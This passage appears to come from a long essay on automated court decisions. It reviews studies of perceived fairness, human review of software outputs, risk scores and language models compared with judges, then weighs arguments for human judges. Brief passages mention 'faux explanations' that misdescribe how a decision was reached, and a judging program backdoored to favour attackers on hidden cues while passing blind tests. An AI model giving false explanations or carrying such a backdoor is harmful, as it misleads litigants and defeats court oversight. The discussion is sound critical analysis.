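| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

Overall, people rated the high-involvement version fairest and the machine least fair, although the machine still scored above the midpoint of 4. Ratings of the human and low-involvement versions did not differ detectably overall, but in school admissions people rated the human as clearly fairer.

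The advantage of a human over a machine ranged from almost nothing for police searches to 0.29 points for refugees and 0.45 for schools. This order matches how complex Hermstrüwer and Langenbach consider the tasks, as they think crime is the easiest of the three to predict and success at school the hardest. But the machine's ratings hardly changed between tasks, while the human's rose from 4.51 to 5.15, so people may instead have trusted police officers less than school boards, especially after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. The school decision also came from a group, which may have seemed fairer than one official's opinion.

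In both this study and the later research on courts, a procedure in which the human does little seemed about as fair as one in which the human works alone. The results differ on whether greater human involvement raises the fairness rating. Among public officials, moving from low to high involvement added 0.36 points, while in the court research people were insensitive to how intensely the judge reviewed the recommendation. The court research had almost five times as many participants, so it would probably have detected a difference of that size.

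The wording may explain the disagreement. Low involvement by an official meant that in most cases nobody checked the algorithm's analysis, whereas a judge who conducts a brief review has looked at the case. People may care more about whether someone looks at the case than about how thoroughly they do it. That would explain why a brief review counts for as much as a thorough one in court, while ratings fall when an official usually doesn't check the analysis.

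The tasks differ too. All three officials had to predict something, such as whether a pupil would graduate, and a second estimate clearly helps with prediction. Participants thought high involvement was the most accurate arrangement, and this perceived accuracy accounted for much of its advantage over the human alone. Of the court decisions, only bail depends mainly on prediction. Someone who sees sentencing as a moral judgment might find less benefit in having two analyses.

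People may also give judges credit for their office. A judge who glances at a recommendation still has years of training and a duty to be impartial, while a police officer who relies on software may seem to be avoiding work. No one has tested these explanations directly. A simple test would use the same two descriptions of the human's work for a judge and for a police officer.

The studies also differ on why people rate a machine as less fair. Beliefs about accuracy explained more than a quarter of the fairness gap in the bail experiment but none of it here, where participants thought the machine about as accurate as the human (4.83 against 4.90) and still rated it as less fair. However, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked how often the judge decides correctly, whereas Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked how accurate the underlying prediction was. A person could trust a machine's estimate of the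 risk of violence and still think it wrong for a machine to order searches.

In both studies, every version with a human reviewer allowed the reviewer to overrule the machine. The ratings may therefore reflect the power to intervene as much as the work of reviewing. To separate the two effects, researchers could describe one judge who reads every file but cannot change the result, and another who can change the result but rarely reads the file.

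### Reasons written for the person

An explanation can also make a decision seem fairer, and for decisions made by a machine it may help more than a hearing does. *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) reports an experiment with 4,250 participants that tested whether giving reasons changes how people see three kinds of public decision.

Giving reasons made both human and machine decisions seem fairer. When the reasons were sufficiently individual, they improved the perceived fairness of machine decisions more, which largely closed the gap with human decisions. By contrast, the hearing and the flowchart in the bail experiment improved the perceived fairness of human decisions at least as much as that of machine decisions. A court could give individual reasons in every case, whether a human or a machine decides, and still expect the gap to narrow.

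A flowchart lets anyone trace the method, but it does not explain why John lost, as an individual reason would. The painter might read that the court awarded "720 euros because the work was incomplete", which could appear in hundreds of judgments. If the judgment instead mentioned the customer's email, the one unfinished wall and the tenth of the price that the court took off for it, the painter could see that the court had considered this particular job.

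Individual reasons may improve the perceived fairness of machine decisions more than that of human decisions because people fear that a machine will overlook what is unique about them, but Henning and Langenbach's result does not prove this.

Earlier research on human decision-makers suggests that people who lose benefit most from being given a reason. According to Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, losers are often the ones who demand a justification, and they accept it more readily when it is specific and seems sincere. About half the parties in court lose, and their cooperation is most in doubt.

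Individual reasons used to take a lot of work because someone had to write them. A language model can now write them for every small claim with almost no human effort, but they can sound specific and sincere without describing how the decision was made. In the Shenzhen courts, a model drafts the reasons after the judge has decided, so they can easily differ from the judge's own. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia warn of "faux explanations" that calm people without being true. Such an explanation could raise fairness ratings as much as an honest one.

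### Human-washing

The effects on the seven-point scale are all fairly small, and a human's presence is only one of several things that produce them:

| Change to the procedure | Gain in perceived fairness | Study |
|---|---|---|
| A human judge instead of an algorithm | 0.47 and 0.58 | Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia |
| A hearing | 0.30 and 0.29 | Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia |
| An interpretable decision | 0.31 and 0.30 | Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia |
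| An official who sometimes analyses the case, instead of none | 0.20 | Hermstrüwer and Langenbach |
| An official who always does so, instead of sometimes | 0.36 | Hermstrüwer and Langenbach |

A brief human review is attractive to a court that wants approval because it takes little of a judge's time. If a court has 10,000 small claims a year and a judge spends two minutes on each proposed order, the reviews take about 333 hours. At an hour each, they would take 10,000 hours. If people see both kinds of review as equally fair, a survey of perceived fairness gives the court no reason to spend the extra 9,667 hours, even if they would improve the decisions.

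Chen and colleagues warn that nominal human oversight may make a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate, a danger they call human-washing. Their finding concerns perception, and they did not find that courts do this on purpose or that brief reviews fail to catch errors. When people rate a procedure as fair because a human is involved, their rating does not show whether that human does anything useful.

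Participants may not have approved of hurried judges. Each read about only one arrangement, so those who read about a brief review could not compare it with a thorough one. Similarly, in Bigman and Gray's surgery experiments, a computer's better success rate won people over only when they could compare it with a doctor's. If a court published how long its judges spend on each recommendation and how often they depart from it, people might become much more sensitive to the difference between brief and thorough reviews. But a lack of comparison cannot be the whole explanation, because Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants also read about only one division of labour and did respond to it.

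Hearings carry the same risk. A court could let people talk to a machine at length without letting what they say affect the result. Participants in a vignette study wouldn't find out, but a real litigant might. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia cite research by Avery and Quiñones in which speaking up made a procedure seem less fair when what people said had little influence on the outcome. A painter who explains the unfinished wall to a machine, and then receives an order that ignores the explanation, may feel worse treated than one who never had the chance to speak.

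## Whether a human reviewer improves the decision

A brief review by a judge can make an automated procedure seem as fair as a human one, but it improves the decisions only if the judge corrects wrong outputs more often than they overturn right ones. Measuring the improvement therefore requires counting both.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose, with invented numbers, that software proposes 1,000 orders and 100 of them are wrong. The judge who reviews them overturns 20 percent of the wrong orders and 2 percent of the right ones. This removes 20 errors and adds 18:

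Errors after review = (100 × 0.80) + (900 × 0.02) = 80 + 18 = 98

The judge is ten times as likely to overturn a wrong order as a right one, which sounds like good judgment. Yet 1,000 reviews remove only two errors overall, because there are nine times as many right orders to spoil. The result changes a lot with the (still invented) rates:

| Situation | Wrong before review | Wrong orders overturned | Right orders overturned | Wrong after review |
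|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 20% | 2% | 98 |
| More perceptive judge | 100 | 60% | 2% | 58 |
| Judge who overturns at random | 100 | 5% | 5% | 140 |
| Worse software | 300 | 20% | 2% | 254 |
| Better software | 20 | 20% | 2% | about 36 |

With the better software, the same judge nearly doubles the number of errors. To correct as many errors as they introduce, a judge must be nine times as likely to overturn a wrong order as a right one in the original example, and 49 times as likely with the better software. As software improves, reviewers therefore have to become more discerning to avoid adding errors.

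The calculation assumes that each order has only two possible outcomes, so overturning a wrong order always corrects it. It also counts all errors equally. A judge who prevents 20 wrongful evictions but wrongly overturns 18 parking fines does far more good than a net gain of two correct decisions suggests.

How often reviewers disagree with the software is, by itself, weak evidence of whether they improve its decisions. The judge in the original example overturns 38 orders. If all 38 were wrong, the number of errors falls from 100 to 62, but if all 38 were right, it rises to 138.

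Officials in Catalonia use software called RisCanvi to estimate how likely prisoners are to reoffend. They disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time, according to research cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). Yet only about 18 percent of the prisoners it rated as high risk went on to reoffend. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when one should question it, though the officials might have reached the same ratings unaided. A high-risk rating also isn't necessarily wrong when the prisoner doesn't reoffend, since an 18 percent risk may be well above average.

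### More confidence, slightly worse predictions

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an experiment that measured both the appeal of human review and its effect on errors. In autumn 2021, 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, estimated the percentile ranks of American high school students in a mathematics test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject.

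Participants chose whether to receive recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and made the two recommendations for each student almost identical. One group had to submit the recommendation from their chosen source, while the other group could change it first.

The first group chose the model 66 percent of the time. The option to make changes raised that share by 7 percentage points and raised people's confidence in the predictions they submitted from 41 to 48 out of 100. But the predictions became slightly less accurate, with the average error rising from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

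Participants changed 63 percent of the recommendations. Their changes were smaller when the recommendation came from the model, which Sele and Chugunova interpret as automation bias. Participants also corrected the least accurate quarter of recommendations, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, slightly less often than the rest (60 percent against 64 percent) and by a smaller amount (9.6 percentiles against 11.3).

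Participants probably couldn't recognise the large errors. A recommendation is furthest off when a student does surprisingly well or badly for someone with their profile, and participants saw only that profile, which the model had already used. They also never learned how any of the students had done, so they couldn't discover that their changes made things worse.

Reviewers in court may do better because they can catch some errors by checking the file. If software reads the shop owner's email as a complaint about the whole paint job instead of one wall, a judge who opens the email can see the mistake. Judges also have legal training, while students in Zurich may know little about American schools.

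Judging is harder in other ways. Unlike a test score, a custody dispute may have no single right answer. The participants also didn't have to establish facts, interpret a law or give reasons. Their task most resembles a bail decision, which depends largely on a forecast.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Agudo and colleagues used a task closer to a trial. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged whether the defendants in three criminal cases were guilty. For each case they read seven witness statements, which either all pointed to guilt or all pointed to innocence. They also received an assessment from what they believed was an AI system, which was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

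About half the participants saw the AI's assessment first, as the officials in Catalonia do. They confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The others gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's assessment and confirming or changing it. Participants could rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low.

In the third case, where the AI's assessment was wrong, 66.2 percent of the people who judged before seeing it were right, compared with 36.8 percent of those who judged after seeing it. When the people who had judged first went on to confirm or change the AI's assessment, only 43.2 percent gave the right answer. In the other group it was 34.2 percent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

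Only 25 of the 150 people simply adopted the AI's error. More than 40 percent of each group settled on a medium probability of guilt, although the witnesses' accounts pointed to one conclusion. A court that checked only whether its judges copied the software's mistakes would miss this effect.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries judged nine cases with clearer witness statements, and the AI was wrong in three. When the witnesses in those three cases pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who had already seen it. Once everyone had seen it, the groups were again about equal, with 31.3 and 29.5 percent getting all three cases right.

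Judging a case before seeing the AI's opinion protects the decision from the AI's errors only if the person doesn't then change their judgment to match it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the human should decide first and the AI should give a second opinion, with another person or a committee settling any disagreement. The last step is essential, because in their experiments a wrong opinion from the AI did about as much damage when it came after the person's judgment as when it came before.

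These results concern the cases in which the AI was wrong, so judging first may still improve accuracy overall. It did in a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, described by Agudo and colleagues, in which people made predictions about defendants awaiting trial. They were most accurate when they made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise it.

### Judges with risk scores

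American judges have used risk scores for years, so researchers can study real decisions as well as experiments. A score might estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime if released. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the evidence. Most scores come from fairly simple statistical formulas that use facts such as age and criminal record. They predict moderately well. In pairs where one defendant reoffends or misses court and the other does not, the first has the higher score roughly 64 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

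The strongest evidence on how judges use the scores comes from the first randomised field trial, which had a sample of 1,891. Judges received a score called the Public Safety Assessment for some defendants but not for others. They followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time, but it made no significant difference to how often they wrongly expected a defendant to reoffend or wrongly expected a defendant not to.

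Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed the trial and found that the score's recommendations were wrong more often than the judges' own decisions, and unnecessarily harsh. The judges seem to have avoided errors by departing from the score's recommendations.

Whether human review improves the decision therefore depends on whether the court would otherwise have used the machine alone or the judge alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a laboratory experiment, also by Green and Chen, in which people predicted more accurately with an algorithm's advice than without it, but less accurately than the algorithm did by itself.

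| Study | Human and machine together, compared with the machine alone | Human and machine together, compared with the human alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sele and Chugunova, test scores | Slightly less accurate | Not tested |
| Green and Chen, laboratory predictions about defendants | Less accurate | More accurate |
| American field trial, bail | Apparently more accurate | No detectable difference |

The effect of overriding a score also depends on the judge. Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 judges and found that some did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose case reports mentioned aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. Extra information improved decisions only when judges knew which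 parts mattered.

Overrides can also introduce bias. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges in Virginia departed from a sentencing tool's advice partly based on the offender's age, job and marital status, usually to be more lenient. For Black offenders, however, departures tended to result in longer sentences.

Algorithms are more consistent than judges. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that judges in New York released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48 percent risk. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it left out their irregular reactions to particular cases. The researchers estimated that an algorithm could cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. But this estimate comes from a simulation in which the court follows the algorithm, and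 judges who can override it may lose some of the gain.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most, and find no evidence that judges rely on them too much. In Virginia, the tool's influence declined over time. The contrast with Catalonia may reflect who uses the tools, since judges are used to making up their own minds. The finding may not extend to newer tools, because the review leaves out software that drafts documents, and it may be harder to disagree with several pages of fluent reasoning than with a single number.

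### Language models against judges

Language models can decide a whole case and explain the result, so researchers can compare them with judges on questions of law as well as prediction. In the war crimes appeal that Posner and Saran gave to GPT-4o, the biggest difference arose when the defendant was sympathetic but precedent supported the conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with about 40 percent of the federal judges. Three of the 31 judges, who had at most an hour for the task, gave reasons that contradicted their own ruling, which GPT-4o never did in 100 runs.

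They repeated the experiment with several newer models. Most of these also followed precedent and decided more like the law students than like the judges, although a few responded to sympathy.

In a second experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a dispute that researchers had earlier given to 61 federal judges, about which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 made no errors and reached the legally correct result significantly more often than the judges.

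Both experiments treat the result that the law supports as the right one. By that standard, if software makes no errors, a human reviewer has none to correct but can introduce new ones. A judge who overturned 2 percent of 1,000 such rulings would create 20 wrong decisions. Many legal scholars, however, think that judges should sometimes depart from a rule when it would lead to a bad outcome, and on this view some of the 20 reversals might be improvements.

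Posner and Saran say that no objective standard can settle whether GPT-4o or the judges decided the war crimes appeal better. They lean towards the judges, because GPT-4o decided like the students and few people would think students better judges than professionals. This argument is weak, because students may be worse at most of a judge's work but better at ignoring a defendant's likeable personality. The judges also upheld the conviction more often when precedent pointed against it than when precedent supported it, by an estimated 15 percentage points after adjusting for how sympathetic the defendant was. That is hard to explain as mature judgment, though the difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance.

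Language models look less reliable when the law does not clearly favour either side. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups acted as judges. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so if only the merits mattered, each advocate should have won about half the time.

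The stronger advocate won 58 to 71 percent of the time on average, depending on which model judged. The strongest advocate beat the weakest from 63 to over 90 percent of the time.

Some of this is desirable, because a fair hearing requires a judge who responds to good arguments. Advocates seemed to do slightly better when they had the arguments from the real case, so legal content probably played a part. The experiment also did not include human judges, who may be just as easy to persuade.

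The effect of argument order is harder to defend. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order, the winner changed in 11 to 58 percent of trials. The large commercial models were the most consistent, at 11 to 18 percent, but even that is a lot when the order has no legal significance. If the painter's claim succeeded only because the software read the painter's side first, the shop owner would have good reason to complain.

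A court could use this weakness to decide which cases most need a human. It could run every case twice, changing the order of the arguments, and send a judge the cases where the result changed. A stable result can still be wrong, but the judge would spend more time on the cases where the software is least reliable.

### Whether accuracy falls with complexity

The evidence gives little support to the common assumption that machines make more mistakes as cases become more complex, at least when the complexity is technical. In the war crimes experiment, the trial judgments averaged about 164,000 words, and GPT-4o, working from summaries, applied the precedent more consistently than the judges did. In the car accident case, GPT-5 made no errors, whether the version involved a fixed rule or a vaguer standard. By contrast, the faulty British maintenance form went wrong on simple arithmetic.

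Sympathy swayed the judges in the war crimes appeal but not GPT-4o. A human reviewer could therefore reduce accuracy, if that means following the law, in some of the emotional cases where people most want a human. In a custody case, however, the law may require the court to consider a child's distress, and none of these experiments shows how well a language model would do that.

Uncertainty seems to matter more than complexity. A risk score uses only a few facts about a defendant, yet it is often wrong because those facts do not determine what the person will do. In the divided appeals, experts disagree about the right answer, so it is unclear what an accurate decision would be, and the models' rulings depended partly on who argued and in what order. A short, simple case can have either problem. For example, the painter's claim may depend on whether the shop owner agreed by phone to leave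 one wall for later, with no record of the call.

This evidence is indirect. The best test of the public's assumption would make the same case steadily more complex and count the errors against a known answer, and none of these experiments did that.

### What makes review effective

Reviewers need enough time to form their own view. Checking a machine's prediction can be harder than making one, according to research by Green that Agudo and colleagues cite, so a court cannot assume review takes less time than deciding.

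Extra time helps a reviewer little without independent information. The participants who predicted test scores saw only the information the model had already used, and their changes made the predictions worse. The best judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues noticed relevant facts in the case reports. In the painter's case, the judge would need to read the email itself, not just the software's interpretation of it. Such information can help the judge overturn more wrong orders without overturning more correct ones.

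Reviewers also need real authority to reject the output. In Catalonia, an official who changes a RisCanvi rating needs a second person's approval, while Agudo and colleagues mention no such requirement for accepting one. This check may prevent some bad changes, but it also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. A court could instead ask judges to give a short reason whether they accept or reject a recommendation, so that neither option is less work.

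Feedback can improve reviewers' judgment over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that untrained people predicted reoffending relatively well in an experiment where they learned immediately whether they had been right. In studies without such feedback, people did considerably worse.

Judges rarely get feedback like this, and what they do get can be one-sided. They may well hear about it when a defendant they released commits another crime, but they can't find out whether someone they jailed would have stayed out of trouble. A judge who learned only from known mistakes could become steadily stricter without becoming more accurate. Appeals reveal some errors in civil cases, but the painter may choose not to appeal over 80 euros.

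A court can produce better feedback itself. For a random sample of cases, it could ask a second judge to decide from the full file without seeing the software's output or the first judge's ruling. Comparing the results would give a rough estimate of how often reviewers overturn wrong outputs and how often they overturn right ones, the two rates the arithmetic depends on. This works best for cases with a clear legal answer. If judges working independently often disagree, the comparison can show how consistent the court is, but not who was right.

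## Arguments over whether legitimate judging needs a human

Many people would want a court to keep its judges even if its software made fewer errors than they did and their review only made the software's orders worse. They think a machine has no right to decide a case, however accurate it is. This is a claim about normative legitimacy, so error rates and surveys are relevant to it but cannot settle it.

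The main arguments for a human share a form. Each starts from something a legitimate court must do, adds that a court cannot do it without a human judge, and concludes that a human must judge:

| Argument | What a legitimate court must do | Why it supposedly needs a human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answerability | Have someone who answers for each decision | Nobody can hold a program to account |
| Reasons | Give the loser reasons that another person stands behind | A program can write reasons but cannot mean them |
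| Contestation | Let the parties challenge what the decision rests on | Parties cannot argue with a system they do not understand |
| Mercy | Notice when a rule would be cruel to this particular person | A program cannot feel for anyone |
| New law | Answer questions that the law has left open | The answers depend on contested values, which people should settle for themselves |
| Independence | Decide without pressure from governments or companies | Whoever controls the program controls the decisions |

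Few people would reject the requirements in the middle column, so the dispute is mostly about the last column. The conclusion that "a human must judge" is also vague. It could mean that a judge decides every case, that a judge hears appeals, or that someone is in charge of the software, and these take very different amounts of judges' time.

### Judging the output

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, rejects the whole approach and argues roughly as follows:

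1. We have judges in order to get sound decisions, with reasons that persuade us.
2. If a program's opinions persuade experts at least as often as those of average judges, and the experts do not know who wrote which, the program supplies what we have judges for.
3. So we should accept the program as a judge, however it works inside, provided it is secure enough against hacking.

A test might compare one program with ten judges on ten cases, with a panel of experts grading the results without knowing who produced them. The program has to match only the average of the judges it would replace, because courts cannot fill every seat with the best judge in the country.

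Volokh also answers those who want a human in the loop by comparing the program to a junior lawyer. Partners at a law firm check each of a junior lawyer's drafts until they trust the lawyer's judgment enough to make them a partner. That overall evaluation then replaces checking each draft. If judges almost never need to revise a program's drafts, Volokh sees no reason not to promote the program too.

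This was a thought experiment in 2019, but GPT-5 has since applied the law more accurately than federal judges in one test, so the second premise is no longer far-fetched for at least some questions of law. Persuasion is still a risky standard, because a program selected for persuading experts may become good at making wrong results look right. Volokh replies that we choose human judges by equally fallible means. For disputed facts, he proposes a different test that uses cases in which the testers know what happened.

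The first premise, that only the output of judging matters, is harder to defend. Even if a pollster could predict the winner of every election, we would not let the pollster appoint the government, because voters are entitled to choose and not merely to get the result they would have chosen. Volokh compares judging to medical diagnosis, where only the output matters, but if judging is also partly like voting, it matters who decides. Most court work probably contains some of each, so the arguments for a human need separate treatment.

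### Answering for a decision and giving reasons

Judges take an oath, sign their orders and can lose office for misconduct, and a program can't do any of these in a meaningful sense. A related constitutional argument is that a state acts through the people it appoints, so an order that no appointed person made may not be an act of the state. Volokh agrees that the US Constitution assumes human judges and that replacing them would generally require an amendment. But an amendment could supply the missing authority, so this argument shows only what constitutions now allow and leaves open whether they should allow automated judges.

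A person can be accountable for a decision without having made it. A court president who adopts a program for small claims could be accountable for all its orders, and could correct its faults more easily than any judge who sees one case at a time. No one had a duty to test the faulty British maintenance form. This accountability is real only if the law names the person and lets them switch the program off. A reviewer with two minutes for each order is in a worse position because they take the blame for software they cannot control.

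Making an official responsible for the system as a whole seems enough for money claims, but less so for prison sentences. An official who answers for 10,000 sentences can defend how the system performs on average, but each prisoner is entitled to ask why their own sentence was right, and compensation cannot give back years wrongly spent in prison.

The demand for reasons is closely related. A judge who tells the painter that one unfinished wall justifies taking a tenth off the bill claims to believe it. Volokh accepts that a program has no "real views" and so can be neither sincere nor insincere. He thinks it should give reasons that support the result, without pretending to report how it got there. He adds that people often cannot tell why they reached a judgment either. Winter (2022), in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, makes the same point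 about judges, whose published reasons may rationalise unstated motives.

This reply leaves out part of standing behind a reason. A judge who gives a reason describes a train of thought and also makes a commitment. If one unfinished wall costs the painter a tenth, the next painter can expect the same, and an appeal court can ask the judge to explain any difference. A court could make that commitment for its software by publishing the reasons as its own and checking that later orders follow them. That would be enough for a bill or a fine. But a criminal conviction also blames someone on behalf of the community, and it is hard to see who is doing the blaming if no person has considered the case.

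Keeping a human judge does not guarantee any of this, because a judge who signs reasons drafted by a model without thinking them through endorses them only formally.

### Contesting the decision

Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, ask why parties should be able to contest what an AI system contributes to their case. They find two reasons in theories of procedural justice. Contestation helps a court correct errors, and it respects the parties, either as people who can reason for themselves or as people whose dignity depends on how others treat them. They think an approach based on the last view, which focuses on relationships, could protect contestation best because it considers whether people can use their rights in practice.

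Whether legitimate judging needs a human affects what a court has to explain. A general explanation describes how a system usually works and how well it performs, while a specific one gives the grounds for a particular output. ADELE, a pilot system that can predict case outcomes for Italian and Bulgarian judges, offers only general explanations. Brazil's INACIA uses a language model to assess whether cases have legal merit and gives specific reasons for each assessment.

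Even specific reasons can misdescribe what the system did. Suppose the software cut the painter's bill by a tenth because it misread the invoice date, then explained the cut with a paragraph about the wall. The painter could spend the whole appeal arguing about the wall and never find the mistake. A faithful explanation therefore matters a great deal if the purpose of contestation is to correct errors, perhaps enough to justify some loss of accuracy. If the purpose is respect, the painter is owed an honest answer even when it could not change the result.

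This argument does not require a judge to make the first decision. Metikoš and van Domselaar are mainly concerned with tools that assist judges. With these tools, having a human decide can make a decision harder to contest, because the parties may not know what information the judge got from the software. A fully automatic order with published rules and a clear calculation could be easier to challenge. But the parties need to be able to complain to someone who would not repeat the program's mistakes. If the painter argues that the software misreads invoices, the same software is ill-suited to assess that claim. The argument therefore supports access to a human after the decision for any task where someone can lose something, and a human decision beforehand only where a later correction would come too late.

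### Mercy and attention to the individual

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, thinks AI can help judges with masses of documents but should never replace them. He holds that judging depends on empathy with people's "failings and their follies", and that moral and emotional responses matter alongside logic (Scottish Legal News, *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, 2026). Chief Justice Peter Quinlan similarly fears that a lack of conscious experience could turn law into something "inhuman" (Neilson, *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night*, 2026). *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* cites Tania Sourdin and Richard Cornes, who argue that AI judges could not respond as well as human judges to the emotions behind a case.

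Volokh replies that we want merciful judgments, whether or not the judge feels mercy. If a panel compares a program's sentences with those of human judges, without knowing which are which, and finds the program's wiser and more compassionate, its lack of feeling does no harm. Feeling can also mislead. In the simulated war crimes appeal, legally irrelevant sympathy swayed only the human judges.

However, a test on a limited set of cases is least informative about mercy, which matters most in unusual cases. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions tend to rely on what people can quantify and leave out the rest, which changes the nature of the decision. A sentencing program might weigh age, record and offence well but be unable to consider that the defendant stole to pay a dying brother's rent. This objection applies less to language models than to risk scores, because language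 models can read such a story, but they can still consider only what somebody has put in the file.

The lawyer Zoe McCallum argued that AI knows the law thoroughly and does not judge differently at different times of day. Downes (2026), in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, replies that humans can sense variations in people's circumstances that they cannot name or explain. This takes the case for human judges too far. Humans may have this ability, but a judge who relies on something they cannot name gives the losing party nothing to contest, and prejudice feels much the same to the judge. People who want human judges for their intuition therefore want a different kind of judge from those who want human judges to give reasons.

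Mercy needs discretion, so the argument that it requires a human judge is strong for sentencing, custody and evictions that a judge may postpone, but barely applies to interest on a debt. A fixed parking fine falls in between. The law may allow no exception, but a driver who was taking someone to hospital might reasonably want a person with the power to waive the fine.

### New law

Eric Alston and William Lehr identify three kinds of case that existing law does not settle, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026). A case may be novel, as when a court must decide whether a customer is bound by an order that an AI agent placed. The law may be imprecise, as when everyone agrees on what a painter did but not on whether the work was "reasonable". Or the judge may have to weigh things that have no common measure, such as a child's safety and the child's bond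 with a parent. They argue that computation cannot replace judgment in such cases, because the rules rest on human values that people dispute and keep renegotiating.

AI can still contribute to an open question. A language model can write a competent opinion on the AI agent's order, and could write an equally competent one for the other side. The stronger point is about authority, because somebody has to choose between the two opinions, and the choice will bind people who were not in court.

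Volokh would let elected officials choose among AI judges with different judicial philosophies, which would give the judges democratic authority. He suggests replacing the programs about every three years. For the most controversial questions, he is willing to add an all-human council that could review the AI supreme court's decisions. This is a considerable concession from the leading defender of robot judges, though it would affect few cases.

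The argument is strongest for appeal courts, whose rulings become precedents. It would reach too far if it covered every imprecise rule, because ordinary trials are full of words like "reasonable". A wrong ruling on the painter's work binds only the painter and the shop owner. But software can create a rule that nobody decided on, because if it applies the word "reasonable" the same way in 10,000 cases, builders will start to work to that standard. A court that automates such decisions needs a person to notice the pattern and decide whether it should be the law.

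### Independence from whoever builds the system

A government that wants to influence its courts has to pressure many judges, some of whom will resist or tell others. If one program decides most cases, the government only has to influence whoever maintains it. Winter regards this as a greater long-term threat to liberal democracy than bias or secrecy, and warns that AI courts could contribute to digital authoritarianism. Constitutional lawyers have long studied how to protect and regulate the people who judge. Appleby, for instance, studied judges as key constitutional actors before writing *Returning to the Human Judge in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

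Private companies can have the same power. Winter notes that the company behind COMPAS, a score that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, kept the formula a trade secret while courts in more than 20 American jurisdictions used it for bail and sentencing.

Volokh points out that people bribe and threaten human judges, and that presidents can appoint judges who will vote their way, but thinks mass interference is a greater danger with AI. Attackers could alter a program so that it favours them only when certain cues appear in a case. Such a program might pass every blind test and still be corrupt, which is a serious problem for a theory under which only the output matters.

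Publishing the code and letting anyone test the program would help, but it would also let a rich litigant run thousands of versions of an argument through the program to find the wording that triggers a favourable mistake. A court could instead use several programs from different suppliers and give control over them to a body that the government cannot dismiss.

Adding a judge to each case protects independence only if the judge often forms a separate view. A judge who nearly always follows the program's recommendation passes on whatever influence went into it. The argument from independence is strongest where the state is a party, as in criminal, tax and benefits cases, and weakest in private arbitration, where both sides can agree on the program. It applies to simple cases as much as to complex ones, because a government with a budget deficit has more to gain from biasing a million simple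 tax penalties than one difficult tax case.

### The courts people have now

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, legal scholar Aziz Huq considers whether accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, individual treatment, or harm to others could justify a general right to a human decision, and finds that none of them does. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Huq wants us to insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

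Reasons that don't justify a right to a human decision in every case can still justify one in some. Huq's argument is therefore a much bigger problem for a law that requires a human to decide parking fines than for one that requires a human to decide prison sentences.

Winter argues that AI need only do better than human judges, a comparison critics often leave out when they list AI's faults. The main evidence is the New York bail simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues. When the researchers kept the number of people in jail constant and made release rates equal across races, the algorithm still cut missed court dates and rearrests by 23 percent. When they instead kept the crime rate at the judges' level, the algorithm jailed 40.8 percent fewer African Americans and 44.6 percent fewer Hispanics.

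Winter sees a democratic benefit in such figures because they let voters see the choice between safety, liberty and equality that individual rulings conceal. This is a good argument for using an algorithm to set bail policy, but a weaker one for letting an algorithm decide cases. It also applies poorly to custody, where nobody can measure how the other ruling would have turned out. Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, also rejects the idea that human and machine bias are equally bad. Machine bias can be harder to detect, and a single system can spread it through many cases.

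Delay is a more practical argument against requiring a human judge in every case. People are entitled to a decision within a reasonable time, but some courts have too few judges to give them one, so the requirement leaves some people with no decision. *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (rawveg, 2026) put India's backlog at more than 56 million cases in June 2026. For someone at the back of that queue, the alternative to a decision by a program may be years of waiting. Hasday (2025) analyses robot judges as a trade-off in which faster decisions might justify some loss of accuracy, or some uncertainty about it.

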